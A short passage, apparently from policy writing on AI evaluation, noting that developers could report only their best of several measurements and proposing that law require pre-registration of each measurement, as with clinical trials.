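Developers could also measure a system several times and report only the best score. To prevent this, the law could make them register each measurement before they run it, as drug companies register clinical trials.
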